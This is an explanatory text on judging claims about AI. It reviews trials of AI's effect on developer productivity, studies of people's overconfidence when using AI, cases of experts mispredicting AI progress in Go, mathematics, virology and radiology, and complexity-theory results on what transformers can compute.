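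Even an expert's experience can go out of date. One of the five expert readers caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches. The next AI articles came from o1-pro, which often used contractions and colloquial language. The reader mistook these for signs of a human author and caught 17% of the articles, then none once the researchers had instructed the model to sound more human.

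## Judging reports of how much AI helped

People who use AI at work often report that it saves them a lot of time. In September 2026 the business school MIT Sloan quoted one of its economists, who had heard of tasks that used to take a day now taking minutes. Such reports are harder to judge than reports that AI answered a question correctly. An accountant can check a chatbot's answer against the tax code. But if she says the chatbot saved her an hour, she is relying on an estimate of how long the job would have taken without it, because she did the job only once.

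The change in time is T₁/T₀ − 1, where T₁ is the time with AI and T₀ is the time without it. The accountant can measure T₁ with a clock, but she has to estimate T₀. If the job took two hours with the chatbot and she thinks it would have taken three without it, she will report saving a third of the time, even if it would really have taken two and she saved nothing. Redoing the job without AI wouldn't settle what T₀ was, because she would already know the answer. Comparing the job with last month's wouldn't either, because those jobs may have been easier or harder.

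Researchers get around this problem by randomly choosing which of many tasks people do with AI. Each task is still timed only once, but the two groups of tasks will be about equally hard on average, so the average time for the tasks done without AI can be used to estimate how long the others would have taken without it.

### A trial in which developers misjudged their own speed

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial of this kind at METR, the organisation that also measures time horizons. They recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They brought real jobs that their projects needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up jobs that looked likely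 to take more than two hours.

Before each job, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that job. The developers completed 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developers earned $150 an hour, usually recorded their screens, and reported the time each job took, including any changes that a reviewer asked for.

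The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. Most of the economists were academics or doctoral students, and the machine-learning experts came from leading AI companies and universities. They all received a detailed description of the study and could earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate forecast.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | A job that takes 60 minutes without AI would take |
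|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the jobs | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers were slower with AI, but after months of using it they still believed it had made them faster. The experts overestimated AI's help even more than the developers did, although experts have more often underestimated how fast AI's benchmark scores would rise.

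The developers had a fair idea of which jobs would be long. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without, where 1 is perfect. Years of work had given them feedback on that, but they had none on how long a job done with AI would have taken without it. Feedback is one of Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting an intuition.

The size of the slowdown is less certain than the table suggests. In the raw data, jobs with AI took 34% longer, but by chance they were also slightly harder, judging by the forecasts that developers had made before the coin toss. The researchers corrected for this with a regression:

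log *T* = α + β·*AI* + δ·log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time the job took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The coefficient β measures the effect of allowing AI on jobs with the same forecast, and *e*^β − 1 converts it into a percentage change in time. This gave the figure of 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. AI may therefore have slowed these developers only slightly, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they believed they had made.

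### Why the tools slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. One was the developers' optimism, which may have led them to use AI on jobs where it didn't help. Another was that they knew their code so well that AI could add little, and the slowdown was greater on the kinds of job they had done most often. A third was the size and complexity of the projects, which were about ten years old on average and had more than a million lines of code.

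The two remaining factors were that the tools had low reliability and lacked information nobody had written down. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's code suggestions, and often had to tidy up the ones they accepted. One developer explained that he and his colleagues knew which odd line of code had to stay because older data depended on it, but that this was very hard to convey to a model. In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it.

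The evidence for each factor is much weaker than the evidence for the slowdown, because dividing 246 jobs into smaller groups leaves so few in each that one developer can change the result. For example, the only developer with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice helps. Then a second developer, who had misreported their experience, told the researchers that they belonged in the same group. With their jobs included, the estimated gain fell to roughly zero.

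The developers may also have cared about more than speed. Some said that work with AI felt like less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Someone who says "it made me faster" may partly mean that the work was easier, which is a real benefit that timing the work doesn't measure.

Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI slowed most developers or people in other occupations. They thought AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models, or better use of the same tools, could reverse the result even for the developers they studied.

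### The trial repeated with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took an estimated 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so these results alone don't rule out that AI made no difference.

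METR thinks these results probably understate the benefit, because some developers and tasks were missing from the data. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they were unwilling to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, in case the coin toss ruled out AI.

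Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each by hand, and AI shortens them by 10%. The tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 18.2 hours with it, a saving of 52%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the study, the researchers will measure a saving of 10%. People will hold back more such tasks as AI becomes more useful, so this kind of trial will get worse at measuring the effect.

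The argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with most, and the first trial is a reason to doubt that they do. Its participants also liked AI, and they kept using it while it was slowing them down. But they misjudged a difference of minutes on a typical job, and it's much harder to be wrong about whether a job took two hours or 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which was probably another reason people didn't want to work without AI.

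It is harder to tell which way other faults in the data skew the results. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long the agent's task had taken them. Some switched to work that suited the agents, and an hour saved on that work may be worth less than an hour saved on what they would otherwise have done. METR calls its data very weak evidence of the size of any improvement, but based on its conversations with participants, it thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

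It is therefore a mistake to cite the 19% slowdown as the present effect of AI on programmers, because it describes 16 people using the tools of early 2025 and METR no longer thinks it holds. The second trial does not measure the tools of late 2026 either, because developers have changed models several times since it ended. The finding from 2025 that is still useful is that experienced professionals who had used a tool for months were wrong about whether it saved them time at all.

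### More code, but how much more software?

Researchers can also measure the effect from company records, which don't rely on memory or on people agreeing to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review, and merging adds it to the product. The study used records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

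In early 2025, active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests each per month. By April 2026 they submitted 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. By the company's own measure, the increase was 2.31 times. The company had met its target, but other things also changed in that time, so AI did not necessarily cause all of the increase.

To separate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and adjusted for how output changed over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. If a new user's output rises by 50% while these colleagues' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is an increase of about 36% (1.5 ÷ 1.1). The main estimate, from 564 developers with enough months of data, was that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer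 first took up AI, and the rest of the increase came as they used it more.

The true figure could be much lower. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and a productive developer will accumulate more AI-written code simply by producing more code. Two stricter methods gave estimates of roughly 14% and 18% for the average effect since adoption, and neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time, but they say they are more certain of its direction than its size.

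They also looked for signs that staff had inflated the count. The easiest way would have been to split work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Pull requests that fixed bugs increased more than those that added features. Some of the fixes may have repaired faults in new AI-written code, but the records couldn't show how many.

Much of the burden fell on the people who review code. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, although code that is hard to maintain would take longer to cause trouble. The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer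 between July 2025 and April 2026.

He and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect, because the company they studied was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on its use. AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the increase was not statistically significant. This fits the METR trial, whose developers worked on old, complicated projects.

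A merged pull request is only a step towards something people can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the work past that step, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who took up an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week of the previous year, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

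| What the researchers counted | Amount after adopting AI, as a multiple of the amount without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 1.3 |

A developer who reports writing 17 times as much code and a customer who sees 30% more releases could both be describing the same tools accurately. The 180% increase in commits, the figure people are most likely to quote, lies between the two. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, as at He and colleagues' company, and may have done so just as they were starting a busy project, which would itself account for some of the increase. Demirer and colleagues reduced this risk by matching people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks, but only random assignment could remove it.

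Their explanation for the shrinking gains is that each stage combines the output of the stage before with human work, such as reviewing the code and deciding what to release, and that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when two inputs cannot replace each other at all and rises as they become more interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output *Y* depends on code *C* and human effort *H* as follows:

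*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. If AI doubles the amount of code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code, output would rise by only 26%, because the fixed amount of human effort limits it. That limit would change if AI also took over the reviewing, as it had begun to do at He and colleagues' company.

Counting releases also has a weakness, since a release may contain anything from a single small fix to a year's work. The researchers therefore also looked at new applications on Apple's App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Overall, the number of new applications had grown since mid-2025, but their total use in the three months after launch had not increased on any of the four sites. Many of the additional applications may have been poor, or people may need more time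 to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they leave out software that companies write for their own use.

### Whether people who know more about AI judge better

The engineer who expects AI to take over tax work might accept all this and still argue that people who understand the technology can tell when it is helping. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, a preprint since retitled *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser*. They gave 246 American adults 20 logic questions from a law school admission test and had them use GPT-4o on every one. The participants then estimated how many they had got right and filled in a questionnaire about their knowledge of AI.

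They got an average of 13.0 right and thought they had got 16.5. People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by slightly more. The correlation was 0.21, so this rating accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Ratings of practical skill with AI, and of the ability to appraise it critically, had no clear relationship with overestimation.

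Participants reported their own knowledge of AI and were not tested on it. People who rate their understanding of AI highly may also tend to rate their logic highly, which could produce a correlation of this size even if technical knowledge had no effect on judgement. The participants were also members of the public, few of whom are likely to have built AI systems. The study is therefore poor evidence that technical knowledge makes people worse judges of their own results with AI. But it found no sign that such knowledge made them better, and neither did the METR trial, in which machine-learning experts were about as wrong as economists.

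The participants also estimated that they would have got 11.6 questions right without AI, so they believed AI had added about 4.9 right answers. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who took the same questions without AI averaged 9.5, which puts the real gain nearer 3.5. That figure is rough because the two groups took the test in different studies. Unlike METR's developers, these participants were correct that AI had helped them, but they overestimated how much.

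A second experiment by Fernandes and colleagues suggests that AI neither causes this overconfidence nor corrects it. They offered 452 people a bonus for estimating their scores accurately and gave GPT-4o to only some of them. Those with AI overestimated their scores by 3.8 points, and those without it by 3.9.

### Questions to ask about a reported gain

When a manager says that AI has doubled her team's productivity, the first question is what she is comparing it with. It may be her impression of how the work used to go, last year's figures, or similar work that people did without AI over the same period. Last year's figures are better than an impression, but comparing against them means crediting AI with the effects of every other change since then, including new staff and new targets.

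How much AI helped also depends on what doubled. If it was lines of code or draft reports, it matters how many reached a customer and whether the customer had any use for them. If it was the speed of one task, it matters how much of the week that task takes up. If writing code fills 30% of a programmer's week and AI halves the time it takes, the programmer saves 15% of the week. The team's net saving is smaller if colleagues then spend longer reviewing the code.

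It also helps to check whether the figure omits failed attempts, the time spent correcting output, the price of the tools, or the people who tried AI and gave up. Omissions can also hide benefits, as they probably did in METR's second trial. Like any other claim about AI, the manager's claim should include a date and the name of the product.

Finally, it helps to ask how she would have found out if AI had made no difference. The developers in METR's first trial had no way of finding out until somebody timed them. Anyone can copy the method on a small scale by listing jobs in advance, tossing a coin to decide whether to use AI on each, and recording the time. The result will be rough, because even with 246 jobs the confidence interval in METR's first trial ran from 2% to 39%. A trial with 20 jobs can detect only a very large effect.

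## Judging what professionals say about AI in their own field

An accountant draws on her training when she says that a tax rule cited by a chatbot doesn't exist, but not when she predicts that no machine will be able to do her job for twenty years.

A tax adviser knows from her training what a task demands. Before she can fill in a return for a client who moved abroad in June, she has to establish where he was resident and when, and he may not know himself. She knows which errors are easy to miss, because a return can add up and still claim a relief that the client isn't entitled to. She also knows what good work is, such as a memo that will protect the client if the tax office challenges it. Someone without her training who tested a chatbot on tax would probably check the arithmetic and miss all of this.

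A tax professional doesn't learn from her work how fast AI is improving or which of her tasks are hard for a machine. She has a strong sense of which tasks are difficult, but it comes from watching people, who learn some parts of the job in a week and others in ten years.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky made similar observations in the 1980s, and the idea is now called Moravec's paradox. A common explanation is that millions of years of evolution made recognising a face or crossing a room feel effortless, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels like hard work. Minsky added that people are least aware of what their minds do best. An expert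 describing her job will therefore tend to list the parts that take effort, and may leave out the parts that are hardest to automate.

A task can also be harder or easier for an LLM than for a person because of what people have written down. A tax question that spans three countries is hard for an accountant because few people have read the law of all three, but a model may have trained on all of it. But a model may lack knowledge that nobody has written down, as the developers in METR's first trial found.

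Mathematics gave a clear example in early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 32% of *FrontierMath*, a set of very hard problems for testing AI, when it could run Python code. Yet *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an online post from that time, reported that its author had not got the model to solve any recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Part of the reason may be that FrontierMath asks only for a final answer, while the olympiad asks for a proof. The gap didn't last, since other systems reached the olympiad's gold-medal standard that summer.

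Moravec's paradox is a reason to discount the argument "this takes us ten years to learn, so a machine won't manage it soon", but it gives no better estimate of when a machine will. It also doesn't mean that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. Many tasks are easy for both or hard for both, and people seldom remark on those.

### Go players and AlphaGo, 2016

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, and for a long time AI researchers found it the hardest game. In January 2016 Google's AI company DeepMind revealed that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, the previous October without losing a game. Many Go players had thought computers would take generations to reach their level.

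DeepMind then arranged a five-game match in March against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world. In February, Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. According to The Asian Age, he told reporters that the program had been slightly weaker than he was in the October games and had not had enough time to improve. He added that the result would be really hard to guess in a year or two.

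Lee was less confident on the day before the match. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* reports that, after DeepMind's staff explained the algorithm to him, he thought it might have acquired some human intuition. He still expected to win, because he thought it was still hard for AI to match human intuition. In The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo* (2016), he says he might not win 5–0 or 4–1 after all. AlphaGo won the first three games and took the match 4–1. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) describes how its creative moves in the second game surprised the professional commentators.

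Lee seems to have read the October games well. Other Go experts also found errors in them, particularly a lack of awareness of the whole board, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. But outsiders couldn't know how much the program had improved since. A professional of Lee's age would hardly get stronger in five months, whereas AlphaGo could learn by playing itself day and night.

His mistake was also smaller than people usually suggest. He expected AlphaGo to become a real threat within a year or two, and it took a few weeks. Not all Go professionals agreed with him. Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary-general of the International Go Federation, gave the two sides equal chances.

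### Mathematicians and FrontierMath, 2024–2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, released FrontierMath late in 2024 with funding from OpenAI. It consisted of several hundred unpublished problems with exact answers that a computer could check, and the best systems solved fewer than 2% of them. According to *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025), Fields medallists Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers called the hardest problems exceptionally challenging, and Tao thought they would "resist AIs for several years". Wolf also quotes Igor Pak, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who expected AI to solve some problems within five or ten years and others perhaps not for fifty.

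The people behind the benchmark felt much the same. Yang-Hui He, one of the later problem-writers, recalls in the lecture text *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) a feeling that the benchmark would be safe for years and that machines would not score above 5%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 25% in 2025.

By then Epoch had commissioned a harder set, called Tier 4. Thirty mathematicians, including Yang-Hui He, met in Berkeley in May 2025 to write problems that a professional might give to a collaborator or a very gifted graduate student. Participants quoted by Research in Poland (2025) said no mathematician could have solved all 50. The scores below come from Wolf, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Google's paper *AI co-mathematician* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

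| Date | System | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI's o4-mini | 6.3% |
| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 98% |

Tao had been talking about an easier set than this one, and the harder set fell less than two years after he spoke.

The last jump in the table is probably too large. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, so 19 had something wrong with them. Earlier systems may have lost marks for some correct answers. Google's system also probably cost more to run than the others Epoch had tested, which makes its score hard to compare with theirs.

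OpenAI's role is another reason for care, because the company paid for the benchmark and can see some of the problems. Epoch checked whether this access might have affected GPT-5 Pro's results. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems that counted towards the score, and Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in two runs, and five of them were among the withheld 20. That is no sign of cheating, but the check doesn't cover later models.

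Epoch AI had also interviewed Tao, Gowers, Richard Borcherds (another Fields medallist) and the olympiad expert Evan Chen around the time of the launch, and the interviews help to explain why "several years" was too long. Tao said that models were bad at learning from failed attempts. He and Chen also pointed out that a specialised area may have only a dozen relevant papers to train on. Both were reasonable descriptions of the systems of 2024. But Epoch notes in its write-up that the interviews did not cover one possible remedy, using reinforcement learning to improve a model's chains of reasoning, which OpenAI had already done with its o1 model. Yang-Hui He counts reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards among the main causes of the progress that followed, along with more computing time per question and access to tools such as Python and proof-checking software.

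In mathematics too, how hard a problem is for people was a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Yang-Hui He gives a sample problem by Ken Ono that most other mathematicians could not understand, because it takes expert knowledge of two branches of number theory. A model can draw on the literature of both. He also reports that in May 2026 an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, using methods from a neighbouring field that specialists did not usually use.

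### Biosecurity experts and a virology test, 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when LLMs would reach certain levels of skill. One question asked when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to reach the capability level the survey asked about until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 was already at that level in April 2025, within months of the survey. The paper describes the experts as having relevant knowledge by any ordinary standard. Most had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

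The result came so soon after the forecasts that models must already have been fairly close to the threshold when the respondents answered. Many of the forecasts were too late by five years or more, which suggests that those respondents were wrong about the present as well as the future. The study doesn't establish why. People need years at the bench to learn to troubleshoot experiments, so the experts may have assumed that a model would need something similar. But the generalist forecasters also expected it to take until about 2030, so the mistake wasn't limited to biologists.

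FRI later found people in the same field making the opposite mistake. In a mid-2025 trial, 153 beginners had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks. Some could use LLMs and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many would finish.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
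|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest from the result, but much of their error was unrelated to AI. They overestimated how well beginners would do even without LLMs, by about 23 percentage points. As Minsky's remark would suggest, virologists can easily underrate the difficulty of laboratory technique that has become routine for them. There were only 17 virologists, and Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between groups are noisy.

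Together, the two studies fit Moravec's paradox well. Virologists and their colleagues underestimated AI on written questions, which LLMs answer by drawing on text, and overestimated how much it would help a beginner do the work by hand.

### Hinton and the radiologists, 2016

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks that helped make modern AI possible. At a conference in Toronto in October 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

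Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016. In September 2025, Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine Works in Progress that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year. Average pay had reached $520,000, up 48% since 2015. These figures point to a shortage of radiologists, which would have been worse if medical schools had taken Hinton's advice.

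Hinton told the Times that he had spoken too broadly. He wrote in an email that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a fair defence of what he said about image analysis. AI tools have matched radiologists at spotting particular diseases in test images, and the Mayo Clinic uses many such tools. But his advice to "stop training radiologists" follows only if reading images is more or less a radiologist's whole job.

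Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as talking to other doctors and patients, supervising scans and teaching. If AI halved interpretation time, a department would save 18% of its radiologists' hours, and a modest rise in the number of scans would use up those hours. She also found that AI tools often do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks, and that regulators and insurers are reluctant to let them work without a doctor.

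A radiologist could have explained most of this to Hinton in 2016. By 2019, Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, was arguing that AI would not replace radiologists, but that radiologists who used AI would replace those who didn't. He was right about at least the first part.

### Whether these cases are typical

In Go, mathematics and virology, the professionals expected AI to take longer than it did. All three tasks had a definite end and a clear way to mark the result, such as who won the game, whether the number was correct or whether the answer matched the key. Developers can easily measure progress on such tasks and often train on similar ones, so progress can be fast. Hinton, the technologist, judged the direction of image analysis fairly well but didn't know what else radiologists did.

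Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and three of them are well known because somebody eminent was wrong. A Go player who predicted in 2005 that no program would beat a champion before 2015 was right, but people rarely repeat such stories. The virology study is better evidence because FRI asked 68 people the same question and recorded their answers before it knew the result, but it covers only one test in one field.

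Professionals who expect less of AI than outsiders do are sometimes closer to the truth. In METR's first trial, the developers expected less help from AI than the economists and machine-learning experts did, and their forecasts were closer to the result. Professionals can also be wary of their own field's confidence. Borcherds told Epoch that he wouldn't put much weight on mathematicians who said AI would never do certain things, because strong chess players had once told him that computers would soon stop improving, and they were wrong.

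Some doubts about AI in mathematics have also held up so far. Yang-Hui He and colleagues proposed a standard for AI discovery that requires a system working without human steering to produce a conjecture interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. He said in a lecture that no major conjecture from an AI had met this standard by autumn 2026. He is not a sceptic, since he claims in the same lecture that AI can now solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time.

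That claim rests on FrontierMath, where every problem has a known answer. Epoch has also collected 49 problems that nobody had solved. By the autumn, AI alone had solved five of them, and people working with AI had solved another five. Human experts had already failed to solve these problems, so a lower score is unsurprising and ten solutions is remarkable. But the five that AI solved alone are only about 10% of the set, far below 90%.

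Tao's views show how an expert's estimate of AI's abilities can go out of date much faster than their account of their own field. In his interview with Epoch, he thought it very unlikely that AI would do mathematical research unassisted within three to four years, a period that isn't over. By August 2026, less than two years later, he was asking an audience to assume that AI would soon carry out a reasonable fraction of mathematical tasks, as described in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). He concentrated on problem solving because AI had affected it most, but he treated it as only one part of mathematics.

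The same distinction helps in judging the accountant's forecast. If she says that AI won't take over her job because tax law is so complicated, she is relying on how hard it is for people, and the engineer can reasonably set that aside. But if she says she spends half her week getting clients to remember or admit things that never appear in their paperwork, he has to explain how his system would do that.

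## Judging arguments from how the technology works

The accountant could also base her argument that no machine will ever do her job on how the machines work. Suppose she tells the engineer that an LLM only predicts the next word, so it can never apply a tax rule to a situation that nobody has written about.

An in-principle argument starts from a fact about how developers build or train a kind of system, derives a limit from that fact, and predicts a failure from the limit. Only this kind of argument could support a claim that a system will never do something. Such arguments can be decisive. For example, we know without testing every calculator that one with an eight-digit display cannot show 123,456,789 in full. But that argument covers only the display, and someone who attaches a printer may get the whole number.

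A good in-principle argument that AI can't do something passes three tests. The technical fact it relies on is true of the system people use, including its tools and reasoning steps. The claimed limit follows from that fact. The person making the argument predicted the failure precisely enough for others to check.

The accountant's fact describes only pre-training and leaves out post-training and any tools that let the finished product search the tax code or run a program. The limit she infers from it doesn't follow, because being able to do a tax calculation helps in predicting its last line, so training on prediction might produce the ability she rules out. Her predicted failure is also too vague, since she could dismiss any success by saying that somebody must have written about a similar case. She would do better to set a problem under a law that passed last week and write down which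 answer would prove her wrong.

Naming the failure in advance matters because someone who already knows that a chatbot gets a question wrong can nearly always find some feature of its design to blame.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Some in-principle arguments about LLMs rely on mathematical proofs. Nearly all LLMs are transformers, neural networks that process text through a fixed stack of layers. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer processes all positions in the text at once, using a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions. After the last layer, the model outputs one new token. Each run through the layers is called a pass, and it uses the same number of layers whether the text is ten words long or ten thousand.

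In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. They compared the transformer with a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn several bits into one. A threshold gate, for example, outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps it needs if its gates can work in parallel.

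TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve at a fixed depth, whatever the input's length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. Adding, multiplying and sorting are all in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that TC⁰ also contains every problem a transformer can solve exactly in one pass. They assumed that the model's internal values have limited precision, with the number of bits growing only as the logarithm of the input's length.

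Tracking the ball in a fairground cup game is probably outside TC⁰. Someone hides a ball under one of five cups, then swaps pairs of cups *n* times. A person follows the ball one swap at a time, which takes *n* steps. A circuit can combine the swaps in pairs, all at the same time, then combine the results in pairs until only one is left, which takes about log₂ *n* rounds. With this method, the circuit's depth still grows slowly with the number of swaps.

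The game belongs to NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve at this slowly growing depth. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fixed depth is enough for every *n*, and no transformer can find the ball in a single pass after shuffles of every length. Under similar assumptions, the theorem also implies that no transformer can solve every system of linear equations exactly in a single pass.

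This theorem doesn't prove that LLMs can't reason through many steps. It applies only when the input is long enough, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, and that may be longer than any problem people care about. Twenty rounds of pairing are enough for about a million swaps. If each round took four layers, that would require 80 layers, and OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 96. The theorem also concerns exact solutions, so a model could be right most of the time without contradicting it.

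The most important restriction is that the set-up covers only a single pass. The 2022 paper notes that this excludes a model that reads its own earlier output, as an LLM does whenever it writes more than one token.

### What reasoning steps add

The following year, the same two researchers studied that case, in which transformers write intermediate tokens before they answer, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023). The model adds each token to the text it reads on its next pass. In the cup game, it can write down where the ball is after each swap. Every new position depends only on the last position and one swap, so each pass requires only a simple computation, and the growing text serves as a memory.

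How much this helps depends on how many steps the model may take. The table's middle column gives a rough number for an input of 1,000 tokens.

| Reasoning steps for an input of length *n* | If *n* = 1,000 | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log *n* | 10 | Only problems in L, which a computer can solve with working memory in proportion to log *n* |
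| In proportion to *n* | 1,000 | At least every problem like the cup game, where it is enough to keep track of a fixed number of possible states |
| Any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² | 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as some fixed power of *n* |

Ten steps therefore add very little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific reasoning problem that a logarithmic number of steps would help solve. That many steps are probably still too few to decide whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets, but about *n*² steps are enough.

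The last row comes from two simulations. Write TIME(*t*) for the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about *t* steps, and CoT(*t*) for those that a transformer can solve with about *t* reasoning steps. Here *t* may depend on *n*. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the result is:

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²)

The sign ⊆ means "is contained in". To prove the left half, Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer that imitates a Turing machine. It writes one token for each step and uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote in a given place. To prove the right half, they had a computer imitate the transformer. The computer needs roughly the square of the number of steps, because each new token can draw on all the earlier ones. If *t* is a fixed power of *n*, both ends of the formula are within P, and so are the problems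 the transformer can solve.

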